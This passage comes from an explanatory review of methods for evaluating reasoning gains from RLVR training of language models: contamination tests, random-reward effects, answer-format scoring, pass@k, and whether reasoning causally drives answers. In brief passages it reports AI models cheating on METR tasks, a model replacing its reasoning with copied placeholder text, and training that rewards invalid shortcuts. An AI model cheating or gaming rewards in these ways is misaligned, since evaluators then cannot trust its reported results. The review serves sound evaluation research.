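Across the 14 comparisons, the published scores were higher than the new ones by 2.2 points on average, and about half of that gap came from Open-RS3. In 6 of the comparisons, the new score was higher. Tu and colleagues treat these differences as evidence of how sensitive scores are to the set-up, because some of the published figures used other measures or settings.

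A trained model can score lower on re-testing and still have improved on its starting model, whose score may change too. Open-RS3, STILL-3 and DeepScaleR all started from R1-Distill-1.5B, which both groups tested under the same conditions as the models trained from it. These are the three models' gains over R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024.

| Model | Gain, Tu and colleagues | Gain, Hochlehnert and colleagues |
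|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | −0.2 points | +1.0 points |
| STILL-3 | +0.3 points | +6.0 points |
| DeepScaleR | +7.4 points | +8.3 points |

Both groups evaluated the models carefully and found a clear gain for DeepScaleR and essentially none for Open-RS3, but they disagree about STILL-3. Some of that disagreement could be chance. Hochlehnert and colleagues also tuned the sampling settings separately for each model, which may have suited STILL-3.

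The length of the reasoning is also part of the budget. In tests by Tu and colleagues, switching on Qwen3-8B's long-reasoning mode raised its AIME 2024 score from 25.4% to 77.3% without further training, while the median response grew from 8,375 to 14,764 tokens. Comparing a model in this mode with one without it would therefore provide little evidence about how their developers trained them.

### Test questions in the training data

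Developers seldom publish their full training data, so an evaluator usually has to look for contamination without seeing it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5's training on huge amounts of web text exposed it to widely used mathematics benchmarks. An evaluator can check for such exposure with a partial-question test, which shows the model the first 80% of a problem, lets it continue with its most likely tokens, and records whether it writes the missing words exactly and whether it reaches the right answer. A model that has never seen the problem should rarely do either.

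Tu and colleagues ran this test on a range of Qwen models and one Llama 3 model. The table gives the results with 80% of each problem visible.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, right answer | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, exact missing words | Llama 3, right answer | Llama 3, exact missing words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 58.0% | 61.6% | 2.8% | 14.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5% | 57.5% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 53.3% | 0% | 16.7% |
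| AIME 2025 | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 6.7% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B came out in 2024, so its training data could not have included the 2025 exam. The model solves only 6.6% of AIME 2025 problems when it sees them in full, so its drop from 58.0% on MATH-500 to 0% on AIME 2025 is weaker evidence than it looks. It is fairer to compare how many problems the model completed word for word, which was 16 of 30 from AIME 2024 but only 3 of 30 from AIME 2025. Those three completions show that some endings are easy to guess, since the model could not have seen the problems before.

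When only 40% of each problem was visible, the model still completed the text exactly for 30% of the AIME 2024 problems and for none of the 2025 problems. Guessing is a much less likely explanation at 40%, because the missing text usually includes most of the numbers.

A right answer to a partial question does not prove that the model memorized the answer. It may have memorized the question, completed it and then solved it. On AIME 2024, the model wrote the exact missing words three times as often as it gave the right answer, so it had not memorized all the answers. Some problems can also be solved without their last words.

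The Llama comparison has a weakness too, since a model that is worse at mathematics will answer fewer partial questions even if it has seen them all. To check whether Qwen models are just better at completing text, Tu and colleagues repeated the test on SimpleQA. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 12.5% of those questions exactly, compared with 19.9% for the Llama model. This is evidence against Qwen models being better at completing text in general, although mathematics problems have more standard endings than factual questions.

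The test can miss contamination. A model may have trained on a translation or paraphrase of a problem, or on a version with only the numbers changed, and be unable to recite the original. It may also have seen the problem often enough to solve it more easily but not often enough to repeat it. A failed completion therefore does not show that a test set is clean. Even when a completion succeeds, the test does not measure how many points the model gained from contamination.

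The result also depends on the set-up. Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when shown 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 41.2% of the problems exactly, while *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites another study's figure of 54.6% for the same model.

New problems avoid most of these difficulties. *Reasoning or Memorization?* introduced a program that generates arithmetic problems of any length and difficulty, and *Checking the Checkers* reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean test of this kind. But arithmetic covers a small part of mathematics, and a new exam is clean only for models released before it.

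### Gains from random rewards

Contamination became a central question in RLVR research after Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 2025 with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Some Qwen scores rose even when wrong answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

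The result is surprising because a random reward favours no response over any other, so training should push the model towards and away from each response equally on average. If random rewards give 21.4 points, only the other 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained with ordinary RLVR clearly depended on rewarding the right answers. A developer can measure this difference by training a second copy of the model with random rewards.

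One explanation is that training brings out memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B through training on incorrect rewards and measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell while that of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Yan and colleagues traced the effect to a group of middle layers in Qwen, and they could raise or lower its scores on the contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons there.

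This is good evidence that memory contributes to Qwen's gains, but the analysis used a weak test for memorization. Yan and colleagues counted a question as memorized if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question that the model solves half the time, both before and after training, would meet this condition one time in four by chance. Yan and colleagues also found a small gain on LiveMathBench, their clean test. They suggest that the model had learned to format its solutions better, because it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

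Another explanation is that training strengthens useful habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its reasoning as computer code, and Shao and colleagues proposed that random rewards reinforce this through clipping, a limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.2%, while a token at 85% can rise to 100%. Random rewards would then favour whatever the model already tends to write.

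Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that this bias is too small to act as a useful signal. They agree that clipping makes a model's output more predictable, but found that this was not enough to improve accuracy. They also report that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, which neither Qwen-Math's contamination nor its use of code would explain. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that random and other uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two types of task, even though the model almost never reasoned in code. However, Chen, Li and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

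Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide the strongest evidence that contamination is not the full explanation. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and two versions of OLMo-2-7B. One came from the end of pre-training, the long first phase on mostly web text, and the other from early in mid-training, which uses more selective and task-focused data. They collected a set of responses from each version, then trained both versions on both sets with the same random rewards. Each row covers 16 runs, and the last column is calculated from the others.

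| Source of responses | Version in training | Accuracy at start | Best run | Mean gain | Mean gain without the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 points | +0.2 points |
| Pre-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 points | +0.4 points |
| Mid-training | Pre-training | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 points | +2.3 points |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 points | +11.7 points |

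The most striking rise, from 13.5% to 80.0%, comes from a single run, and the other 15 runs in that row hardly improved on average. The last row is more convincing because its gain does not depend on one run. Picking the best run by its test accuracy uses the correct answers, even if the training did not.

Mao and colleagues conclude that the mid-training version already had abilities it was not fully using, and that training could help it use them even when the reward carried no information about which answers were right. In a further experiment, they replaced the training problems with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and end with the answer in a certain format. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs, but never exceeded 23% without the instruction. The model may have learned to apply its knowledge of arithmetic,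 or simply to finish with an answer in the requested format.

These explanations can all be partly true. Memorization probably matters most for Qwen on older tests, but it cannot explain OLMo's gains on new problems, and Qwen's tendency to write code cannot explain Llama's gains.

### Answers in the right place

Format alone can have a large effect on a score. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) notes that in experiments by Shao and colleagues, rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B just for putting an answer in a box raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers.

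Lyu examined whether the same thing happens when a model trained on mathematics appears to improve in other subjects. A multiple-choice scoring program must find the chosen letter in the model's text. If the base model ends with "The correct answer is B" and the trained model writes B in a box, a program that reads only boxes marks only the second one correct.

Lyu scored the same outputs with public scoring programs and with one that accepts an answer either in a box or in the text. On 500 science questions from ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning depended heavily on which program scored the answers.

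| Where the program looks for the answer | Gain |
|---|---|
| Only in a box (two programs) | +30.6 points |
| In a box or an explicit statement (Lyu's program) | +9.8 points |
| In a box, then for letters in the text | +1.0 points |
| On a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

Even 9.8 points is probably too high, because Lyu's program missed some of the base model's answers that the program in the third row found. Across 46 comparisons on three multiple-choice tests, using four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with Lyu's. By this measure, 82% of the gain measured by the public programs came from answer format. The figure was 77% when other language models, rather than Lyu's program, read a sample of the responses.

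The result does not apply to every model or test. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained by a different method, only about 2% of the gain came from formatting, because the base model already used boxes when asked. On ordinary mathematics problems, base and trained models both boxed nearly all their answers, so box-reading programs measured almost no gain from formatting. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied box-reading programs to tests that their developers had not used them for, so we cannot infer from the 82% how much of any published gain came from formatting.

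### Faulty tests and scoring rules

A benchmark can also mark correct work as wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, a model fixes problems in real software and its code must pass a set of tests. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in February 2026, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4% of those audited, or about 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original fix can therefore score higher than one that finds a different correct fix, which a faulty test may reject.

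The harness, the program that presents tasks to a model and manages its memory, can change a score as much as training does. On the same day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation gave GPT-6 Astra scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The lower score came from the Foundation's standard harness, and the higher one from a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The 62.7% score is the one to compare with other companies' models, since the 99.9% score shows what the model can do with software built for it.

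A model's score can also depend on how evaluators count cheating. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated.

The rule for scoring cheating matters because cheating may be common on hard tasks. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if the evaluator drops those 20 tasks. Dropping them assumes that the model would have succeeded at the same rate on them as on the others, which is optimistic if it cheats mainly on tasks it cannot do.

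### A reporting checklist

Tu and colleagues propose that anyone who claims RLVR improved a model should report at least the following information about both the trained model and the model it is compared with.

| What to report | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts and sampling settings | A gain from extra attempts |
| A curve of accuracy against number of attempts | A gain that appears at only one budget |
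| Results from at least three seeds, with their spread | A gain that could be chance |
| Questions declined, and accuracy on questions both models answered | A gain from guessing more often |
| A calibration score such as ECE | More confident errors |
| The same outputs scored with several judge prompts, if a model is the judge | A gain that depends on the judge's wording |
| Text matching with available training data, and partial-question tests at several lengths | Memorized questions |
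| Results on at least one test set that passes those checks | A gain limited to contaminated tests |
| Dataset versions, prompts and filtering rules | Differences that others could not reproduce |

Three seeds are too few for small tests. If two models each have three AIME runs with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, a gap of nearly 8 points could be due to chance. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs. The standard also does not cover answer format. Lyu recommends naming the scoring program, reporting how often it finds an answer in the base model's output, and scoring the same outputs with a second program.

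### A worked comparison

Comparing DeepScaleR with its starting model, R1-Distill-1.5B, shows how these checks work together. The table uses results from Hochlehnert and colleagues, who ran each model ten times on the first three tests and three times on MATH-500. The ± figures are standard deviations between runs. The last column is the standard error of the gain, which is the square root of the sum of the two models' squared standard deviations, each divided by the number of runs.

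| Test | R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR | Gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.3% ± 5.2 | 30.3% ± 4.3 | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 71.5% ± 3.9 | 76.2% ± 4.6 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| MATH-500 | 84.9% ± 0.3 | 87.8% ± 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

On both AIME exams, the gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to come from luck in sampling responses. Hochlehnert and colleagues write that recent methods' improvements on AIME 2024 lie within the range of the starting model's scores. That test is too strict because it compares an average of ten runs with the spread of single runs.

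The choice of problems adds more uncertainty. Averaged over the 60 problems in the two exams, the gain is 8.2 points with a standard error of 1.7. If the true gain varies between problems with a standard deviation of 25 points, this adds a standard error of 25 / √60, or 3.2 points, for a combined standard error of about 3.6. The 95% interval for the gain on similar new problems would run from about 1 to 15 points. DeepScaleR is probably better, but its advantage could be much smaller or larger than 8 points.

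Contamination is also an unlikely explanation, because the gain on AIME 2025 is almost as large as on AIME 2024. Some other models show a larger gap between the two gains. Oat-Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raised accuracy from 20.7% to 28.0% on AIME 2024 but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on AIME 2025.

Longer reasoning cannot explain DeepScaleR's gain either. In tests by Tu and colleagues, its median response on AIME 2024 was 9,780 tokens, against 16,363 for R1-Distill-1.5B. But the shorter responses may have helped. Hochlehnert and colleagues cut off both models' responses at about 32,000 tokens and found that responses close to that limit were nearly always wrong. If R1-Distill-1.5B reached the limit more often, some of DeepScaleR's gain came from finishing its responses within the limit. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show how much of the gain this explains.

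## Whether training improves the reasoning itself

Even after a model's higher score has passed the checks for chance, contamination, random rewards and answer format, the model may have improved in any of three ways. It may reliably find solutions that it used to find only occasionally, solve problems that it could not solve before, or reason more soundly. Each can happen without the others, and a rise in ordinary accuracy alone does not show which occurred.

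| Possible improvement | Most direct evidence | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable use of existing ability | Higher accuracy on one attempt, on problems the base model sometimes solves | Better answer formatting |
| Newly solvable problems | Success where the base model fails in many attempts | Lucky guesses, or too few attempts by the base model |
| Sounder reasoning | Valid steps that the answer depends on | A judge that prefers the trained model's style |

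### Success within k attempts

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, helps to separate the first two. An evaluator could sample exactly k responses to each problem and look for a correct one, but the result would be noisy. The standard method samples a larger number n, counts the c correct ones, and calculates how often a random selection of k responses would include at least one of them:

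pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n, so the fraction is the share of selections with no correct response. With one correct response out of four and k = 2, three of the six pairs contain no correct response, so pass@2 is 0.5. This estimate is right on average. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ gives 0.44 here and is too low on average.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves them with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and the trained model with probabilities of 0 and 1.

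| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

After training, the model always solves one problem and never solves the other. The trained model is better for a user who takes the first answer, but the base model is better for a user who can check 32 answers. A programmer with unit tests can check that many, but a patient with a medical question usually can't.

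A low pass@k does not prove that an ability has disappeared. If training had reduced the chance of solving the first problem to 0.1% instead of zero, the trained model would still score only 0.52 at 32 attempts but would reach 0.82 at 1,000.

### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts.

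On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, another 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 before RLVR and 20 after it, including only one it had not solved before. The programming result is harder to dismiss, because a program seldom passes a set of unit tests by luck.

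Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. Researchers often call this sharpening. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so the test can detect new ability.

In a more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and kept 821 others from the same collection for testing.

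| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | Pass@256 | MATH-500: pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By step 450, pass@256 on the new problems had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. The drop was very small at first and grew with training. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH-500, and three of them also did on the new problems. RLVR therefore does not always reduce the number of problems a model can solve, though longer training did here.

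Part of the trained model's loss in pass@k comes from its less varied responses. Its pass@k improved slightly when its temperature was raised until its output was as varied as the base model's, but it still trailed the base model.

### Evidence of newly solvable problems

Other training methods may do more to improve reasoning. Tu and colleagues describe ProRL, a method from Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) that trains for much longer, with a KL penalty and periodic resets. Models trained this way reportedly find solutions that sampling from the base model does not, and they improve most on tasks where the base model does badly. Tu and colleagues also cite work on theorem proving in which combining extra reward for unlikely correct proofs with longer training improved success when the model had many attempts.

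Longer training could plausibly have this effect. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of GRPO groups of 16 contain a correct response to learn from. Training longer gives the model more chances to find one. Practice on related problems may also raise the success rate until correct responses become common enough to reinforce.

But it is hard to show that a problem is new to a model. By the 3/n rule, 256 failures with no successes are still consistent with a success rate as high as about 1.2%, so a base model that seems unable to solve a problem may just need more attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) also note that ProRL's developers acknowledged some loss in pass@k alongside the new reasoning patterns. They cite another model, AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers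 reported gains in pass@k at up to 1,024 attempts.

The difference between a new ability and a very rare one matters little to most users. If training takes a model from solving a problem once in a million attempts to solving it half the time, the model is far more useful.

### Requiring valid reasoning as well

Pass@k counts a correct answer however the model reached it, which is a serious weakness when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed uniformly among 1,000 answers would be right at least once in 1,000 tries with probability

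1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

With 1,024 guesses per problem, a person choosing uniformly at random from the possible answers would get about 19 of 30 problems right, as many as Yue and colleagues' trained model did. Language models do not guess uniformly, but some of their rare successes may still be luck.

Wen and colleagues therefore propose CoT-pass@k, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for written reasoning. It uses the same formula but replaces c with the number of responses that have both a correct answer and valid reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with a variant of GRPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model kept a clear lead in CoT-pass@k on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024.

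One of the base model's answers shows why the two measures differ. The problem concerned a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model wrongly claimed that the rhombus must be a square and that its diagonals cross on the hyperbola, but it still reached the correct answer, 480.

The lead was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found valid solutions, and there was no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to Minerva's many physics problems and free-form answers, since DAPO-Qwen-32B was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

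### Problems with the judge

CoT-pass@k depends on a model's judgement of the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 check each solution three times. They calculated the score three ways, accepting a solution if any, most or all of the checks passed it.

As in tests for rare failures, more attempts make it more likely that the judge will make at least one mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts a correct answer with invalid reasoning in 0.1% of a model's responses, 1,000 attempts will include at least one such mistake 63% of the time. Checking each response repeatedly helps only if the judge sometimes catches a wrong step that it missed on another check.

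Mistakes of this kind probably did not create the trained model's lead, because they would mostly help whichever model produced more invalid solutions. Wrongly rejected solutions are a bigger concern. The judge had instructions to flag missing steps and incomplete justifications, so it may have rejected valid but brief solutions from the base model.

Wen and colleagues checked difficult cases by hand, but they focused on flawed solutions with correct answers, so their check doesn't measure how often the judge rejects valid solutions. They also report that, for every case, at least one of the three rules gave the correct classification. This is weak evidence because whenever the checks disagree, the "any" rule accepts the solution and the "all" rule rejects it, so one of them has to be right.

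Yue and colleagues checked responses by hand and found less difference between base and trained models. They removed AIME 2024 problems that a model could guess without reasoning, then read the correct responses to problems with a success rate below 5%. The base model had solved seven of these problems. Six could be judged clearly, and five of those had at least one valid response. The trained model had solved six, four of them validly. On similarly hard school arithmetic problems, the base model reasoned validly on 24 of 25 and the trained model on 23 of 25. These samples are small, and the models and training differed from those of Wen and colleagues. Training may improve the validity of reasoning in some models but not others, and a larger hand-checked sample would show whether the judge exaggerates the difference.

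### Why answer rewards can favour valid reasoning

Wen and colleagues also argue theoretically that rewarding correct answers makes valid reasoning more common. They assume only that valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than invalid reasoning, and that groups are large.

For example, suppose 20% of a model's responses to a question have valid reasoning. These responses reach the correct answer 90% of the time, and the others do so 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The average GRPO advantage is then (0.9 − 0.42) / 0.49 = +0.97 for responses with valid reasoning and −0.24 for the others.

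Training can also strengthen some kinds of invalid reasoning that these averages hide. If an invalid shortcut gives the right answer 80% of the time, its average advantage is +0.77, so GRPO reinforces it too. GRPO also stops favouring valid reasoning on a question once the model answers it correctly every time, because all the rewards in the group are then equal.

The paper's training run is consistent with both the argument and its limits. The share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose throughout training, and CoT-pass@k on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

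### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

A model that writes valid steps may not have used them to reach its answer. It might have settled on the answer first and written the justification afterwards. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning off after each token and makes the model answer immediately:

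CIR = (1 / T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, p_k is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the final answer's probability is 90% throughout, CIR is 0. If it is 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 90% for the second, CIR is about 0.27 with base-2 logarithms.

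The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), removes the answer from the reasoning and gives the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times. A low SR means the reasoning is too vague to lead a reader to an answer.

Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct. An answer can depend completely on a wrong step, and a clearly written mistake can lead a reader to the same wrong answer.

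Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, such as puzzles, geometry and manipulating grids of numbers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In an extreme case, another model, Llama-3.2-3B, ended up replacing its reasoning for a number puzzle with the words "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions.

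The same model was then trained to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason scored about 5 points lower than the one trained to answer directly. On tasks where either measure had ended high, it scored 18 points higher. This supports using the two measures to identify tasks where reasoning matters.

On the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, training improved accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Reasoning probably became more useful there because the model could not reach the answers directly. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from learning the required answer format, because the starting accuracy is surprisingly low. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B got 54.4% of MATH-500 right before training, although that set also includes easier problems.

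Model size matters too. Most tasks ended with low CIR and SR for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whereas SR generally improved for a 7-billion-parameter one.

Developers can improve both measures by changing the reward or the data. On eight tasks where both had been close to zero, supervised training on 64 worked solutions before RLVR raised final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and final SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Adding either measure to the reward also improved both, while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues tested a stricter version of SR that removes such repetition, and that version improved too.

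### Early commitment to an answer

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, asked whether early commitment to an answer is a sign of flawed reasoning. They cut each response at 11 evenly spaced points, had the model answer immediately from each point, and recorded how often these answers matched the final one. They classed a response as prematurely confident if the rank correlation between agreement and position was below 0.4, meaning that agreement did not rise consistently over the course of the reasoning.

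OpenAI's o3-mini looked for logical flaws in the responses of two 32-billion-parameter models, one of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the average number of flaws it found per response.

| Test | Premature confidence | Gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

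The difference is large on CSQA but small on GPQA and MuSR, so premature confidence is a weak guide to whether a particular response is flawed. Wrong answers do not fully explain the difference, because it also appears among correct answers on CSQA. With a slightly higher cut-off of 0.5, o3-mini found flaws in 12.5% of the prematurely confident correct responses and 3.7% of the other correct responses.

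The measure also misses some early commitment, because a rank correlation ignores the size of a change. A model whose agreement rises steadily from 90% to 100% gets a perfect correlation, although it had nearly settled on its answer before it began reasoning. Early commitment can be harmless on an easy question.

The judge can also be wrong here. The paper illustrates a contradictory conclusion with a question about which idea a man would not like. The model wrote that he would probably favour option D and then answered A. The judge treated this as an error, but if the man would like D, rejecting it is consistent with the question.

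Gai and colleagues also examined Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Among 100 solutions from a trained 3-billion-parameter model, the judge found shortcuts in 37.3% of the prematurely confident ones and 11.8% of those that showed gradual confidence. Among correct solutions, the figures were 13.3% and 6.2%. If these percentages cover all 100 solutions, only 17 showed gradual confidence, and the 6.2% is one out of 16 solutions.

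In their training experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning led to more early commitment on harder problems, apparently because the model rarely wrote gradual reasoning that training could reinforce. A reward that penalized early commitment raised accuracy on hard Countdown problems by 42 points and cut the share of flawed reasoning by 48 points. It also raised pass@64 on AIME by 6.6 points. Changing how a model reasons can therefore improve its answers, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

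### Looking for errors inside the model

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B from one RLVR run on school arithmetic. They planted errors in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to detect the errors from the model's internal activity.

Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% during the run, but the probes did not get better at detecting errors. For the added 3, their AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, with differences within the margin of error. Another probe, trained to tell early versions of the model from late ones, reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer but was close to chance during the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

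This conclusion is too broad for such a small test. The first saved version came after 200 training steps, so the study can't show earlier changes, and Wen and colleagues found improvements within 20 steps. Some parts of the network also had little room for improvement. In a follow-up with more examples, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.98 at their best layer. A probe can show that information is present but not whether the model uses it, so a model could learn to act on errors it already represented without changing these results.

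Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which Bangera and Gupta take as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The high starting figure shows that the model could solve most of the problems before training. But the rise fits the model learning to solve new problems at least as well as it fits training sharpening what the model could already do, and it amounts to only three of the 128 problems tested.

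### New and altered problems

If training teaches a general method, the gain should carry over to problems outside the training set. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, the early gains carried over, but the later ones mostly did not. During the first 150 steps, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems and by 15 on new problems from the same collection. From step 150 to step 450, it rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones. If each step used 128 problems, the model had gone through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times by step 450, so much of the later gain was probably specific to them.

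The jump on MATH-500 from 34.5% to 74.4% is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5 had probably seen some of those problems, and Yue and colleagues note that base models often give badly formatted answers when the prompt contains no worked examples.

Transfer to other subjects is less consistent. DAPO-Qwen-32B made large gains on AIME but did not improve on Minerva. Tu and colleagues cite evidence that training brings broader benefits in mathematics, programming and science, while models improve more on logic, simulation and tabular data when the training covers them directly.

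Altering a known problem is a stricter test, because the evaluator can change the numbers, names or irrelevant details while keeping the method the same. The evaluator also has to test the base model on the altered problems, since the changes may make them harder. Suppose accuracy before training is 50% on the original problems and 45% on the altered ones, and after training it is 80% and 60%. Accuracy rose 30 points on the originals and 15 on the altered problems, so half of the gain carried over. The trained model's 20-point drop between the two sets would exaggerate the problem, because the base model already had a 5-point drop.

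Puzzles of different sizes allow a similar test, in which the rules stay the same while the solution gets longer. Tu and colleagues report that reasoning models have failed completely on larger versions even with plenty of computation, but some of these failures came from response-length limits or puzzles with no solution. Evaluators should therefore check that every puzzle has a solution that fits within the limit before treating a failure as evidence about the model's reasoning.
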